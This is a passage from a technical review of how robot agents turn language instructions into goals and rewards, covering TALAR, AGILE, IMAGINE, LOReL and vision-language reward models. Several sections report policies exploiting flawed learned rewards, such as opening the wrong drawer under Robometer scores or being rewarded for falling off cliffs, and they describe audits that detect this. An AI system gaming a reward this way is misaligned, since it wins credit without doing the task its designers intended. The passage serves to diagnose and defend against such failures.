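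TALAR first learns a code for changes of state. Its predicate module receives the states before and after a change, $s$ and $s'$. Two small networks each pick one of five slots, which can come to stand for the balls. Four more networks receive the two states and the picked slots, and each outputs a 1 or a 0. The result is a list of 14 bits, such as

$$\underbrace{1\;0\;0\;1}_{\text{predicates}}\;\;\underbrace{0\;1\;0\;0\;0}_{\text{first object}}\;\;\underbrace{0\;0\;0\;1\;0}_{\text{second object}}.$$

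A hard choice between 0 and 1 normally blocks the gradient, so the networks use the Gumbel-softmax, a technique that makes such choices trainable.

The descriptions provide the training signal. Pang and colleagues hide two pieces of each description and train the system to restore them from the remaining words and the 14 bits. In "push the ___ ball to the ___ of the blue ball", the remaining words don't reveal the colour or the direction. The module can reduce the loss by putting that information in its code:

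$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log f\big(w_i \mid b(w_{\setminus M}),\, g(s, s')\big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $w_i$ the hidden word, $b$ the pretrained encoder BERT applied to the rest of the sentence, $g$ the predicate module, and $f$ a small network that predicts the word.

The module can't be used on a new instruction, because the state after the change doesn't exist yet. The second step therefore trains a translator, BERT followed by a variational autoencoder, to produce the same 14 bits from the sentence alone. Finally, the policy is trained by reinforcement learning with the translator frozen. The simulator rewards progress towards the target position and adds a bonus for reaching it.

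The learned predicates don't have to match human ones. One was mostly 1 when the destination ball was blue, and another when it was purple. A third had no obvious meaning. An engineer therefore learns less from reading these predicates' values than from reading DECSTR's nine named facts.

### Where TALAR's gain comes from

Pang and colleagues compared TALAR with policies that received either BERT's encoding, through a layer trained together with the policy, or a one-hot code for each sentence. They also tested versions of TALAR that kept the separate translator but replaced the predicates with either an unstructured list of bits or a list of continuous numbers. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last column uses the training wordings with mistakes added, such as "on front of" or a missing "the".

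| Goal vector | Training wordings | New wordings | Wordings with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR, predicates | 99.9 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| TALAR, unstructured bits | 99.8 | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| TALAR, continuous numbers | 99.8 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT, bits | 64.0 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| BERT, continuous numbers | 60.7 | 54.0 | 57.5 |
| One-hot code | 86.5 | 47.6 | 62.1 |

On new wordings, the three versions of TALAR score within about one point of each other, which is less than the usual variation between runs. The predicates therefore can't explain the lead of 14 to 24 points over the BERT baselines. All three versions share a code learned from described changes and a translator trained before the policy.

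With errors in the sentences, the continuous code falls ten points behind predicates. Unstructured bits do almost as well as predicates, so the advantage seems to come from using bits at all. Rounding is a likely reason. If a missing word shifts the translator's output only slightly, the bits stay the same, while continuous numbers carry the change to the policy. Pang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the BERT baselines, where bits also beat continuous numbers.

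In the later conference version, *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation* by Pang, Yang and colleagues, the system predicts the next word instead of hidden ones, and a plain network replaces the variational autoencoder in the translator. In the first version, the same replacement had lowered performance on new wordings by 8.4 points. The conference version repeats the success rates on training wordings but omits the table for new wordings and the test of continuous codes, so the 78.3% and the comparisons based on it apply only to the first version. Both versions highlight a 13.4-point improvement on the ball task, which compares TALAR's 99.9% with the one-hot code's 86.5% on wordings that both had trained on.

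Other results in the conference version support the idea that the gain comes from separating translation from control. The policy with BERT's continuous encoding succeeded 95.3% of the time with one wording per goal but only 60.7% with nine, while TALAR stayed at or near 100%. The extra training data can't fully account for this gap, because baseline policies that Pang and colleagues first trained to imitate the recorded movements still did worse than TALAR after reinforcement learning.

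In the second environment, a robot arm performs six kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, and ChatGPT wrote 50 wordings of each. Here Pang and colleagues replaced the learned predicates with a hand-made code that has one slot per task. With a translator of the same design, an agent using this code learned about as fast as TALAR and reached about the same success rate. An engineer with a handful of known goals may therefore need only a label for each goal and a model that assigns sentences to labels. Predicates become more useful when there are too many combinations to label.

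### Finding a picture that fits the sentence

DECSTR and TALAR both need thousands of descriptions from their own environment. *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) avoids this by using a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. A simulated humanoid stands next to a cube and receives requests such as "holding a blue box" or "headstand". The translator searches for a body position that fits the request, and a policy trained to reach arbitrary positions then moves the humanoid toward it.

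They first build a library of 2.5 million positions of the humanoid and the cube. For every position $q$, they render pictures from three angles, and the model turns each picture into a vector. A request $x$ also becomes a vector, and the score of a position is its average similarity to the request:

$$S(q, x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} f_{\text{image}}\big(\text{render}_k(q)\big) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(x).$$

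Since the picture vectors are computed in advance, searching the whole library takes about 0.015 seconds. The system can then adjust the best positions to raise their scores, which takes another 2.8 seconds, and check the results with the full model, which takes 21.1 seconds.

Three angles matter because, from the front alone, a humanoid can appear to hold a box that is far behind it. A library of 600,000 positions chosen to look different from one another gave better matches than a library four times as large built from random movements.

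Cachet and colleagues compared this system with a policy that received the text vector directly. They trained two of these direct policies, each on a different half of their 256 requests, so that they could test every request on a policy that had never seen it. In this test, the retrieval system did better than the direct policy on 205 requests with both refinement steps, on 163 with retrieval alone, and on 120 with the random library. When they instead tested each request on the direct policy that had trained on it, the direct policy did better on 162 of the 256.

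These counts rely on scores from the same pretrained model that chose the target, so a position that the model scored too highly would count in the system's favour. On many requests that involved the cube, neither system did anything that would satisfy a human observer. Cachet and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's weakness at judging relations between objects. That weakness suggests the model would also struggle with "put the red block on the green block", because a picture of the opposite stack contains the same blocks in almost the same places.

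Like a DECSTR goal, a retrieved target has to specify where the blue block goes. Some requests have no final position. Cachet and colleagues give juggling as an example.

### Writing a plan or a formula

For longer tasks, a language model can translate the instruction into a sequence of smaller goals. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperIgor, which does this in a game where the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The instruction "Craft a furnace", for instance, has two unstated prerequisites, a wooden pickaxe and some stone.

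A language model with 14 billion parameters first extracts a common list of subgoals from all the training instructions, so that different wordings of a subgoal map to the same short phrase. It then predicts which subgoals depend on which others and writes several complete plans for each instruction. The policy receives one step of the plan at a time and has to signal the end of each step itself. It gets a reward only for completing the whole instruction, so it has to learn what each step means without step-by-step feedback.

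To make this learnable, Volovikova and colleagues begin training with single-step plans and add a longer plan once the agent has mastered all but one of its steps. They then measure how often each plan leads to success, fine-tune the language model to prefer the plans that work, and train the policy again.

On instructions that combined several goals, SuperIgor succeeded 21% of the time after two rounds, compared with 8% for policies that read the instruction directly. Rewording the instructions barely changed SuperIgor's rate (20%). These rates are low partly because an agent that makes a furnace as instructed still fails if it also achieves something nobody asked for.

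Training the language model to prefer plans that work could make it drift towards plans that are easy rather than faithful to the instruction. The strict test limits this, because an easy plan for the wrong task gets no credit. The feedback also improved the plans. With equal training, success on new combinations of goals was 17% with the fine-tuned language model and 11% when only the policy kept learning.

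A language model can also write a formula in temporal logic for a policy that already follows such formulas. Take "put the red block on the green block, and keep the blue block away from the green one until then". Two candidate translations are

$$\neg\text{close(blue, green)}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{above(red, green)}$$

and

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{close(blue, green)} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{above(red, green)}.$$

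Both are valid formulas with the right predicates, so a grammar check would accept either. The second is wrong because it requires the blue block to stay away forever. An engineer can show the difference without a robot by evaluating both formulas on a short made-up history in which red lands on green and blue then moves next to green. The first formula is true for this history and the second is false. A few such histories for each type of sentence, including some that should pass and some that should fail, can be used to test a translation's meaning as well as its form.

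### Telling translation errors from policy errors

Because the goal is separate from the sentence and the behaviour, an engineer can check after a failure whether the goal matched the sentence and whether the robot reached the goal.

| Goal fits the sentence | Robot reaches the goal | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Translator |
| Yes | No | Policy, or a goal that is too hard to reach |
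| No | No | Translator first, then the policy |
| Yes | Yes | The definition of the goal, if the user is still unhappy |

With DECSTR, a program can answer both questions by comparing lists of bits. The agent failed on 11% of its first attempts. If the generator's precision is about 0.97, unsuitable goals explain at most three of those 11 percentage points, and the policy must account for most of the rest. If the labels in the earlier paper are correct and precision is about 0.93, unsuitable goals could explain up to seven points. A swapped label in a table can therefore change whether an engineer should fix the generator or the policy first.

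A person can look at the target pictures for Cachet and colleagues' humanoid. Some showed the humanoid floating because the pretrained model had misidentified the horizon as a surface to sit or lie on. No policy could have held that position. Other targets were reasonable, but the policy had never learned to hold the cube. Still others fitted the request but demanded great skill. For "pulling an imaginary bow and arrow", the model seems to have treated the cube as a quiver. Failures on these difficult targets look like policy errors, although a translator that accounted for difficulty could have chosen easier ones.

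TALAR's 14 bits are hard to read, but an engineer can hold the policy fixed and change only the wording. The 80 goals are the same in training and testing, and the policy succeeds 99.9% of the time on the training wordings. The drop to 78.3% on new ones must therefore come from the translator. The true error rate of the translator is probably higher than the drop suggests, because a policy can succeed by luck. The one-hot code has no trained slot for a new sentence, and yet it led to success 47.6% of the time. If a mistranslated goal succeeds about that often, the share $p$ of correct translations follows from

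$$0.783 = 0.999\,p + 0.476\,(1 - p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.59$. This is only a rough estimate, but it means that the translator may have got about four in ten new wordings wrong.

Another test is to replace the translator with a person. Volovikova and colleagues trained an agent on human-written plans, and it succeeded on 43% of the combined instructions, compared with 21% for SuperIgor. Better plans could therefore improve results substantially, but the agent with human-written plans still failed more than half the time. The difference may not come only from the plans, because the two agents were trained separately and SuperIgor had to learn up to 20 plans per instruction. Giving both sets of plans to one trained policy would isolate the effect of the translation.

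This kind of diagnosis is hardest when the translator and the policy learn from each other. Volovikova and colleagues acknowledge that when SuperIgor stops improving, they can't tell whether the cause is the plans or the policy. The reward is zero whether a plan leaves out a necessary step or the agent hasn't yet learned to carry out one of the steps.

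## Rewarding the agent with a programmed check or a trained classifier

A reward of zero is informative only if the test behind it is correct. For "put the red block on the green block", a programmer who can read positions from the simulator can write that test in a few lines. If the blocks are cubes with sides of length $h$, centred at $(x_r, y_r, z_r)$ and $(x_g, y_g, z_g)$, the reward could be 1 when

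$$|z_r - z_g - h| < 0.1\,h, \qquad \sqrt{(x_r - x_g)^2 + (y_r - y_g)^2} < 0.5\,h,$$

and the gripper isn't touching the red block. The height condition puts the red block one level up, and the distance condition puts it over the green block instead of off to one side. Without the condition on the gripper, the arm could earn the reward by holding the block in place.

The tests for the other five sentences of this form differ only in the colours, but each new relation, such as "next to", needs new code. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, point out that a programmed reward requires a full interpreter of the goal language, so the designer has to know what every permitted sentence means in every possible state. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which the agent can satisfy anywhere on the table and in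 any orientation, wherever the blue blocks are. Even for "above", the designer has to decide whether a block in the top right corner is above one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that only the square immediately above counts.

Early goal languages stayed small in large part because someone had to program the meaning of each new word before it could be used as a goal, even though adding the word to a template took only seconds. In their survey, Colas and colleagues found that most methods relied on goals and rewards that an engineer had defined in advance.

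Programmed checks also make mistakes, especially on real robots, where they must rely on sensors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a failed episode enters the training data as a success when a scripted check wrongly passes it. A policy trained to imitate that episode gets no signal that the episode failed.

### Learning the check from finished examples

In their method, AGILE, Bahdanau and colleagues replace the interpreter with examples of states that satisfy each instruction. They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent moves blocks of three shapes and three colours. The 990 instructions ask for arrangements such as a red circle directly above a blue square, and each episode lasts 30 steps.

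A network called the discriminator receives an instruction $l$ and a state $s$, and outputs a number $D(l, s)$ between 0 and 1. Its positive examples come from a fixed set $E$ of instructions paired with goal states. Its negative examples come from the agent, whose visited states go into a buffer $B$ together with the instruction it was following. The discriminator learns to minimise

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(l,s)\sim B}\big[-\log(1 - D(l,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(l,s)\sim E}\big[-\log D(l,s)\big].$$

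At the same time, the policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat r_t\Big] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad \hat r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(l, s_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $H(\pi)$ is a small bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. Only the source of the reward differs from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training treats every state in the buffer as a failure. This is nearly always correct at first, because an untrained policy almost never satisfies its instruction. But as the policy improves, it fills the buffer with successes, and the discriminator wrongly learns to reject them.

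A short calculation shows how this can cancel the reward. For a given instruction, let $p(s)$ be the share of positive examples that show state $s$, and $q(s)$ the share of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the output that minimises the loss is

$$D^*(s) = \frac{p(s)}{p(s) + q(s)},$$

which exceeds 0.5 only if $s$ is more common among the examples than in the agent's own experience. Suppose the examples for "put the red block on the green block" show the stack at three spots on the table, equally often. The agent has learned to build it at one of these spots, and the finished stack is there for half of its steps. Then $D^* = \tfrac13 / (\tfrac13 + \tfrac12) = 0.4$, and a perfectly good stack earns nothing.

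Bahdanau and colleagues' remedy is to rank the visited states by the discriminator's output, discard the top ones, and use the rest as negative examples. Keeping only the lowest 25% worked best. If the ranking is right, up to three quarters of the buffer can be goal states before any are treated as failures. Keeping more made learning start faster but deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too few is also risky because it discards near misses, such as a red circle one square too far to the left, which are the most informative negatives.

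With this remedy, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. The best agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, but it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra task, it learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the discriminator's early mistakes helped AGILE. During the first 20 million steps, the discriminator had a false-positive rate of 20% to 50%, so the agent got some reward for states that were only close to the goal, and the discriminator became stricter as it improved.

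AGILE also succeeded just as often on the 10% of instructions that Bahdanau and colleagues had held out. Most of these results come from a network whose modules follow the grammatical structure of each instruction. With an LSTM that read the instruction as a plain sequence, AGILE succeeded 97.5% of the time.

The method needs many examples, however. With 8,000, or about eight per instruction, the agent reached 60%, and its best performance took about 130,000. That many are easy to collect if a program can generate them, but such a program already contains much of the knowledge that the interpreter would have needed.

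AGILE is more attractive when examples are easier to produce than a programmed check. To test it in such a case, Bahdanau and colleagues asked the agent to build shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake". The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct final states, of which they used 100,000 for training. They wrote no reward function, so they judged 200 of the agent's final states by eye and found the right shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

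A trained discriminator can still provide useful rewards when the environment changes and the policy it was trained with does worse. Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, which changed how the agent could carry out instructions but not what the instructions meant. Success on instructions that mentioned red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the old discriminator, now frozen, raised it to 69.3%.

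### Learning from what a partner describes

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that starts with no examples and no goals, whereas AGILE needs its examples before training starts. IMAGINE moves around a two-dimensional scene and can grasp the three objects in it. It can also make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants by bringing them water.

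At the end of each episode, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, for example "grasp red cat". These sentences become goals for later episodes. They also provide labels for a classifier. If $G_{\text{said}}$ is the set of sentences the partner used for the final state $s_T$, and $G_{\text{known}}$ contains every sentence it has used so far, the labels are

$$r(s_T, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \in G_{\text{said}} \\ 0 & \text{if } g \in G_{\text{known}} \text{ but } g \notin G_{\text{said}}. \end{cases}$$

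If the arm leaves the red block beside the green one and the partner mentions only that they are close, the state becomes a negative example for "put the red block on the green block". This inference is valid only if the partner mentions everything that is true. A partner who omits an obvious fact creates a false negative. When Colas and colleagues limited the partner to one positive and one negative description per episode, IMAGINE did no better on unfamiliar goals than a version that got full descriptions but couldn't invent goals.

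Colas and colleagues use an LSTM to encode each sentence as a goal vector of 100 numbers. They train this encoder together with the classifier, and the policy receives the same vector. When the agent fails at an episode's goal, the episode still comes with labels for every known sentence, so the encoder can learn before the policy first succeeds.

The classifier applies one shared network to each object and returns 1 if any object scores above 0.5. Colas and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most successes and raises few false alarms. On new states, it scored 0.98 for training sentences and 0.64 for unfamiliar ones. A network that processed the whole scene at once scored 0.60 and 0.22, respectively. But checking objects one at a time can't work for "put the red block on the green block", because neither block satisfies that sentence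 alone. A classifier for such sentences would have to check pairs of blocks, as DECSTR's policy network does.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

Once IMAGINE has a classifier, it can practise goals that nobody has described to it. It looks for pairs of known sentences that differ in one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", and treats the differing words as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then make "grow green tree".

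This method produces 136 new sentences from the full set of training sentences. They include 56 of the 64 test goals, which the partner never describes. Others are ungrammatical, such as "grasp red blue thing", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

With imagined goals, the agent succeeded at 76% of the test goals, compared with 51% without them. Some of the gain came from the classifier generalising correctly where the policy did not, as with growing plants. The partner described growing animals but never plants. Before it began imagining goals, the agent brought plants food about as often as water, and either would have worked for animals. The classifier had learned to recognise growth and rewarded the agent only when the plant got bigger, so practice on the imagined goals taught the policy to bring water.

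The benefit of imagination depends on both networks. When Colas and colleagues used a policy that processed the whole scene at once, success on test goals was 15% with imagination and 17% without. The benefit also depends on the quality of the imagined sentences. When they replaced the unachievable sentences with twice as many random strings of words, the improvement was no longer significant.

Impossible goals do little harm when the classifier is correct. An agent pursuing "grow red lamp" carries water to a lamp, the lamp stays the same size, and the classifier gives no reward. The attempt takes time, but it also leads the agent to try more things with more objects. The greater danger is that the classifier wrongly accepts the result, since the agent would then practise a meaningless behaviour and no partner would correct it.

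### Learning from recorded robot data

Collecting new failures for every version of the policy is slow on a physical robot. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, used existing recordings instead. Their method, LOReL, started with 3,000 episodes of a robot arm at a desk with drawers, recorded while another project's policies were still learning. Crowd workers described the robot's behavior in each episode as a command. This produced 6,000 descriptions, 1,699 of them distinct, and some, such as "do nothing", were unhelpful.

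Nair and colleagues assume only that the change from the start of an episode to its end satisfies the description, not that the robot's actions were good, because the recordings contain many clumsy movements. The classifier $R(s_0, s, l)$ therefore receives the initial image as well as the current one, as Myers and colleagues' image encoder does.

The negative examples are of two kinds. Some pair an instruction with the images from a differently labelled episode. Others keep the right instruction but swap the first and last images, so that a drawer that was opened appears to close. On the real robot, with ten trials per task, the swapped images made a large difference:

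| Task | Success without swapped images | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reaching the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Opening the left drawer | 30% | 90% |
| Opening the right drawer | 0% | 40% |
| Moving the stapler | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 36% | 66% |

The gain is entirely on tasks where something other than the arm has to move. Without the swapped images, a classifier can do well just by checking which object the arm is near. For "put the red block on the green block", swapping the images would turn stacking into unstacking, which involves the same two blocks.

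The robot planned its actions by using a learned video model to predict the results of many possible movements, then carrying out those whose predicted result the classifier scored highest. A pretrained sentence encoder helped with new wordings. In simulation, the success rate fell from 56% to 46% when volunteers rephrased the instructions creatively. With the same encoder trained from scratch, it fell from 40% to 21%.

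Mismatched labels can produce false negatives, as AGILE's buffer does. "Pull the drawer out" and "open the top left drawer" can describe the same event, so an episode with one label may be treated as a failure for the other. Because the data are fixed, this error doesn't grow as the policy improves, but the classifier also never learns from the mistakes of the policy it is rewarding. LOReL compares only two images, so it can't detect how the robot did something, such as whether it closed a drawer slowly.

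Later reward models use whole videos and create more realistic failures. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays part of a successful video forwards and then backwards, so that a robot that had just grasped a cup appears to drop it. The model learns to lower its estimate of progress when this happens. This works with about five demonstrations per task, although a person still has to confirm each success during training. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines rewound videos and mismatched instructions with real failures, in a collection of over a million recordings. Special training may not always be necessary, since *TOPReward* (2026) reports that a general pretrained model separated successes from failures slightly better than Robometer did.

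### What a one per cent error does

Like the false alarms that can complete an "eventually" goal, a classifier's errors add up over an episode. If it wrongly reports success on 1% of the steps in a failed episode, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reward in 30 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

About a quarter of failed episodes earn something, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. This does the most damage at the start of training, when almost every episode is a failure. If the classifier also recognises every real success, 100 episodes look like this:

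| True success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Failures as a share of rewarded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 26 | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 23 | 70% |
| 50% | 50 | 13 | 21% |
| 90% | 90 | 3 | 3% |

How much a false positive matters depends on whether the episode continues after a reward. In AGILE, the agent receives a reward at every step on which the discriminator's output exceeds 0.5, so a lasting success can bring ten or more rewards, while an isolated error brings one. If the episode instead ends at the first reward, an error yields as much as a success, and often more after discounting because it comes sooner.

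Purely random errors may only slow learning down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed noisy yes-or-no rewards for language models and tested their theory on programming tasks. The outcome depended on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of successes that earn a reward and FPR the share of failures that do. When $J$ is positive, the model improves, and noise mainly affects how quickly. When it is negative, training makes the model worse. In the 30-step example, $J$ is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, which is comfortable. With 300 steps, about 95% of failures would earn a reward, and $J$ would be only 0.05.

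Their simplest model gives every wrong answer the same chance of a reward. A robot's classifier is more likely to fail in particular situations, such as when the gripper is holding the red block just above the green one. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a real detector's errors can persist from one step to the next. If they came in runs of ten steps, a 1% error rate would affect only about 3% of failed episodes instead of 26%. These errors are still worse than random ones in the long run, because the agent can learn to hold the block in the position that causes them.

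*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared agents trained with two kinds of faulty reward function. One missed some real successes, and the other gave small extra rewards at certain wrong locations. These false positives did more harm, perhaps because they were tied to places that the agents could learn to seek out.

How well the usual defences work also depends on the type of error. Requiring two positive outputs in a row would cut the 26% to about 0.3% if errors were independent, but would hardly help if they came in runs of ten. Another defence is a higher threshold. *PAKT* (2026), which trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks on a real robot, gives a reward only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. But the right threshold can vary between tasks. Zhang and colleagues rejected a fixed one because their model's outputs covered different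 ranges on unfamiliar tasks.

### How the error appears in training curves

Random errors lift the whole curve. If $p$ is the true success rate and 26% of failures earn a reward, the measured rate is

$$m = p + 0.26\,(1 - p).$$

A robot arm that can't yet stack anything appears to succeed 26% of the time, and a measured success rate of 63% means a true rate of 50%. So a success curve that starts well above zero on a task that random movements can't solve is an early warning that the measured rate is too high.

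If the agent learns to exploit a systematic error, the gap between the measured and true success rates widens. A sudden jump in the measured rate, or rewards that arrive before the arm could have finished the task, would also be suspicious.

Flaws in a learned reward are hardest to notice when true success rises too. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using Robometer's output as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 10.9 points more often. When they used the simulator's own check as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

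Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises moving too far from the initial policy. If an outcome $o$ has initial probability $p(o)$ and average reward $r(o)$, its new probability is roughly proportional to

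$$p(o)\, e^{\,r(o)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Suppose the arm initially puts red on green 10% of the time, puts blue on green 10% of the time, and otherwise builds nothing. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which is the correct order. With $\beta = 0.5$, the correct stack rises to 29%, but the wrong one rises to 24%, because both score far better than building nothing. In one version of a real test with a red cube and a decoy, training on Robometer's scores increased wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. Luo and colleagues had predicted which of three arrangements would cause this before they started training.

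### Checking the reward before and during training

Running an untrained policy is an easy first test for false rewards. If random movements almost never produce a stack, almost every reward they earn is an error. If 300 episodes earn no rewards, an engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such episodes would earn one. The engineer needs to repeat the test during training, because a better policy reaches states that random movements never do.

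If the initial policy already has some skill, Luo and colleagues recommend sorting its episodes by outcome and comparing the average scores. A type of failure that scores well above the episodes it could replace is likely to become more common during training. For the blocks, this means averaging the scores separately for wrong colours, reversed stacks and blocks still in the gripper.

A classifier's overall accuracy can understate how often it rewards failure. The classifier in *GroundedDream* (2026), which rewards a policy for success in imagined episodes, judged 468 of 500 test episodes correctly, or 93.6%. It missed only 8 of the 276 successes. The other 24 errors must be failures it judged as successes, so about 11% of the 224 failures would have earned a reward.

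During training, it helps to keep a separate measure of success that neither the policy nor the reward model receives. *SOLE-R1* uses the simulator's conditions for this, or physical measurements on a real robot. The definition of success has to stay the same throughout. *SOLE-R1* counts an episode as successful if the condition holds at any step, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues look only at the final state, so an arm that builds the stack and then knocks it over succeeds only under *SOLE-R1*'s rule.

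Where no such measure exists, a person can watch a random sample of rewarded episodes, best drawn separately because a sample of all episodes may contain very few rewards early in training. It also helps to record where the rewards occur. When Huang and colleagues mapped them in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they found that an agent meant to fetch a key was being rewarded for falling off cliffs.

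If the audit finds that the agent gets credit for moving the wrong object, more training on the same reward will probably make the problem worse. Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by rendering each simulated episode again after returning every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original place, so a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have opened nothing. Training on scores from these new renderings raised the policy's success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

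## Rewarding the agent with a pretrained model's judgement

Every classifier in the previous section learned from examples of the task, or at least recordings of robots doing similar things. Models pretrained on web images and text cover far more kinds of objects and actions, so an engineer without examples can try using one as the goal-achievement function. The simplest way is to measure how similar the goal sentence is to a picture or caption of the scene. The engineer can also ask a language model to write a reward program, or ask a model to judge the whole episode.

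### Measuring similarity

CLIP, the model that Hamm used to encode text goals, gives an image and its caption similar vectors. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, render a picture of each state and use its cosine similarity to the sentence as the reward:

$$R(s, l) = \cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(l),\, f_{\text{image}}(\text{render}(s))\big).$$

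Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of unlabelled numbers, but suppose there were only three. The first measures how strongly red and green blocks are present, the second whether one block is on another, and the third which block is on top (positive if red). Let "put the red block on the green block" have the vector (3, 2, 1).

| Scene | Image vector | Cosine with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks apart on the table | (3, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
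| Green block on the red block | (3, 2, −1) | 0.86 |
| Red block on the green block | (3, 2, 1) | 1.00 |

The rewards are in the right order, but the wrong stack still gets a higher reward than no stack. If the image encoder doesn't encode which block is on top, the third number becomes 0 for both stacks, so both score 0.96 and the reward doesn't favor the correct one.

Using the raw score as the reward lets the agent learn before its first success, but it also rewards wrong stacks. A threshold of 0.9 would reward only the correct stack in this table. However, it would make the reward sparse again, and a correct stack half hidden behind the gripper might score 0.88 and receive no reward.

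Rocamonde and colleagues used the raw score to train a simulated humanoid, giving it one sentence per task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of them watched 100 episodes of each task and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for putting the hands on the hips, and zero for crossing the arms and for standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid has round feet. Crossed arms and hands on hips both look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish such small differences. For each task, they tested only the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

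On the kneeling task, the three smaller CLIP models tested all led to 0% success, and the largest led to 100%. The rewards' agreement with human labels had improved steadily with model size, so it did not show at what size the agent would start to learn the task. Success also depended on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the largest model led to 36% success. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

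Part of any CLIP score reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the fact that the picture shows a robot. To reduce this, Rocamonde and colleagues add a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", and compare it with the goal sentence. If $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the vectors of the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, and $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, the reward becomes

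$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\rVert^2.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the difference between baseline and goal counts. On the kneeling task, rewards computed with values in between matched human labels better. The method would probably help less with the blocks, because the direction from "a red block and a green block on a table" to "red on green" may be almost the same as the direction to "green on red".

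Rendering and scoring every state is slow. Rocamonde and colleagues used four graphics processors for this work and only one for the learning itself. Cachet and colleagues searched for humanoid positions that match a request. They trained a small network to predict the image vector directly from the positions of the body and the cube, which made scoring up to 40,000 times faster. They also warn that the original scores can jump even when the body moves smoothly, which makes reinforcement learning slow and unreliable.

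### Comparing captions

If a program or another model can describe what the agent just did, the comparison can be between two pieces of text. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, did this with a method called ELLM, which helps an agent explore when nobody has given it a task. A language model reads a description of the scene and suggests goals, such as "chop tree". After each action, a captioner describes what happened, and a pretrained sentence encoder $E$ compares the caption $c$ with each goal $g$:

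$$R = \begin{cases} \cos\big(E(c), E(g)\big) & \text{if this is above a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If several suggested goals match, the agent gets the highest of their scores. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents given exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked nine.

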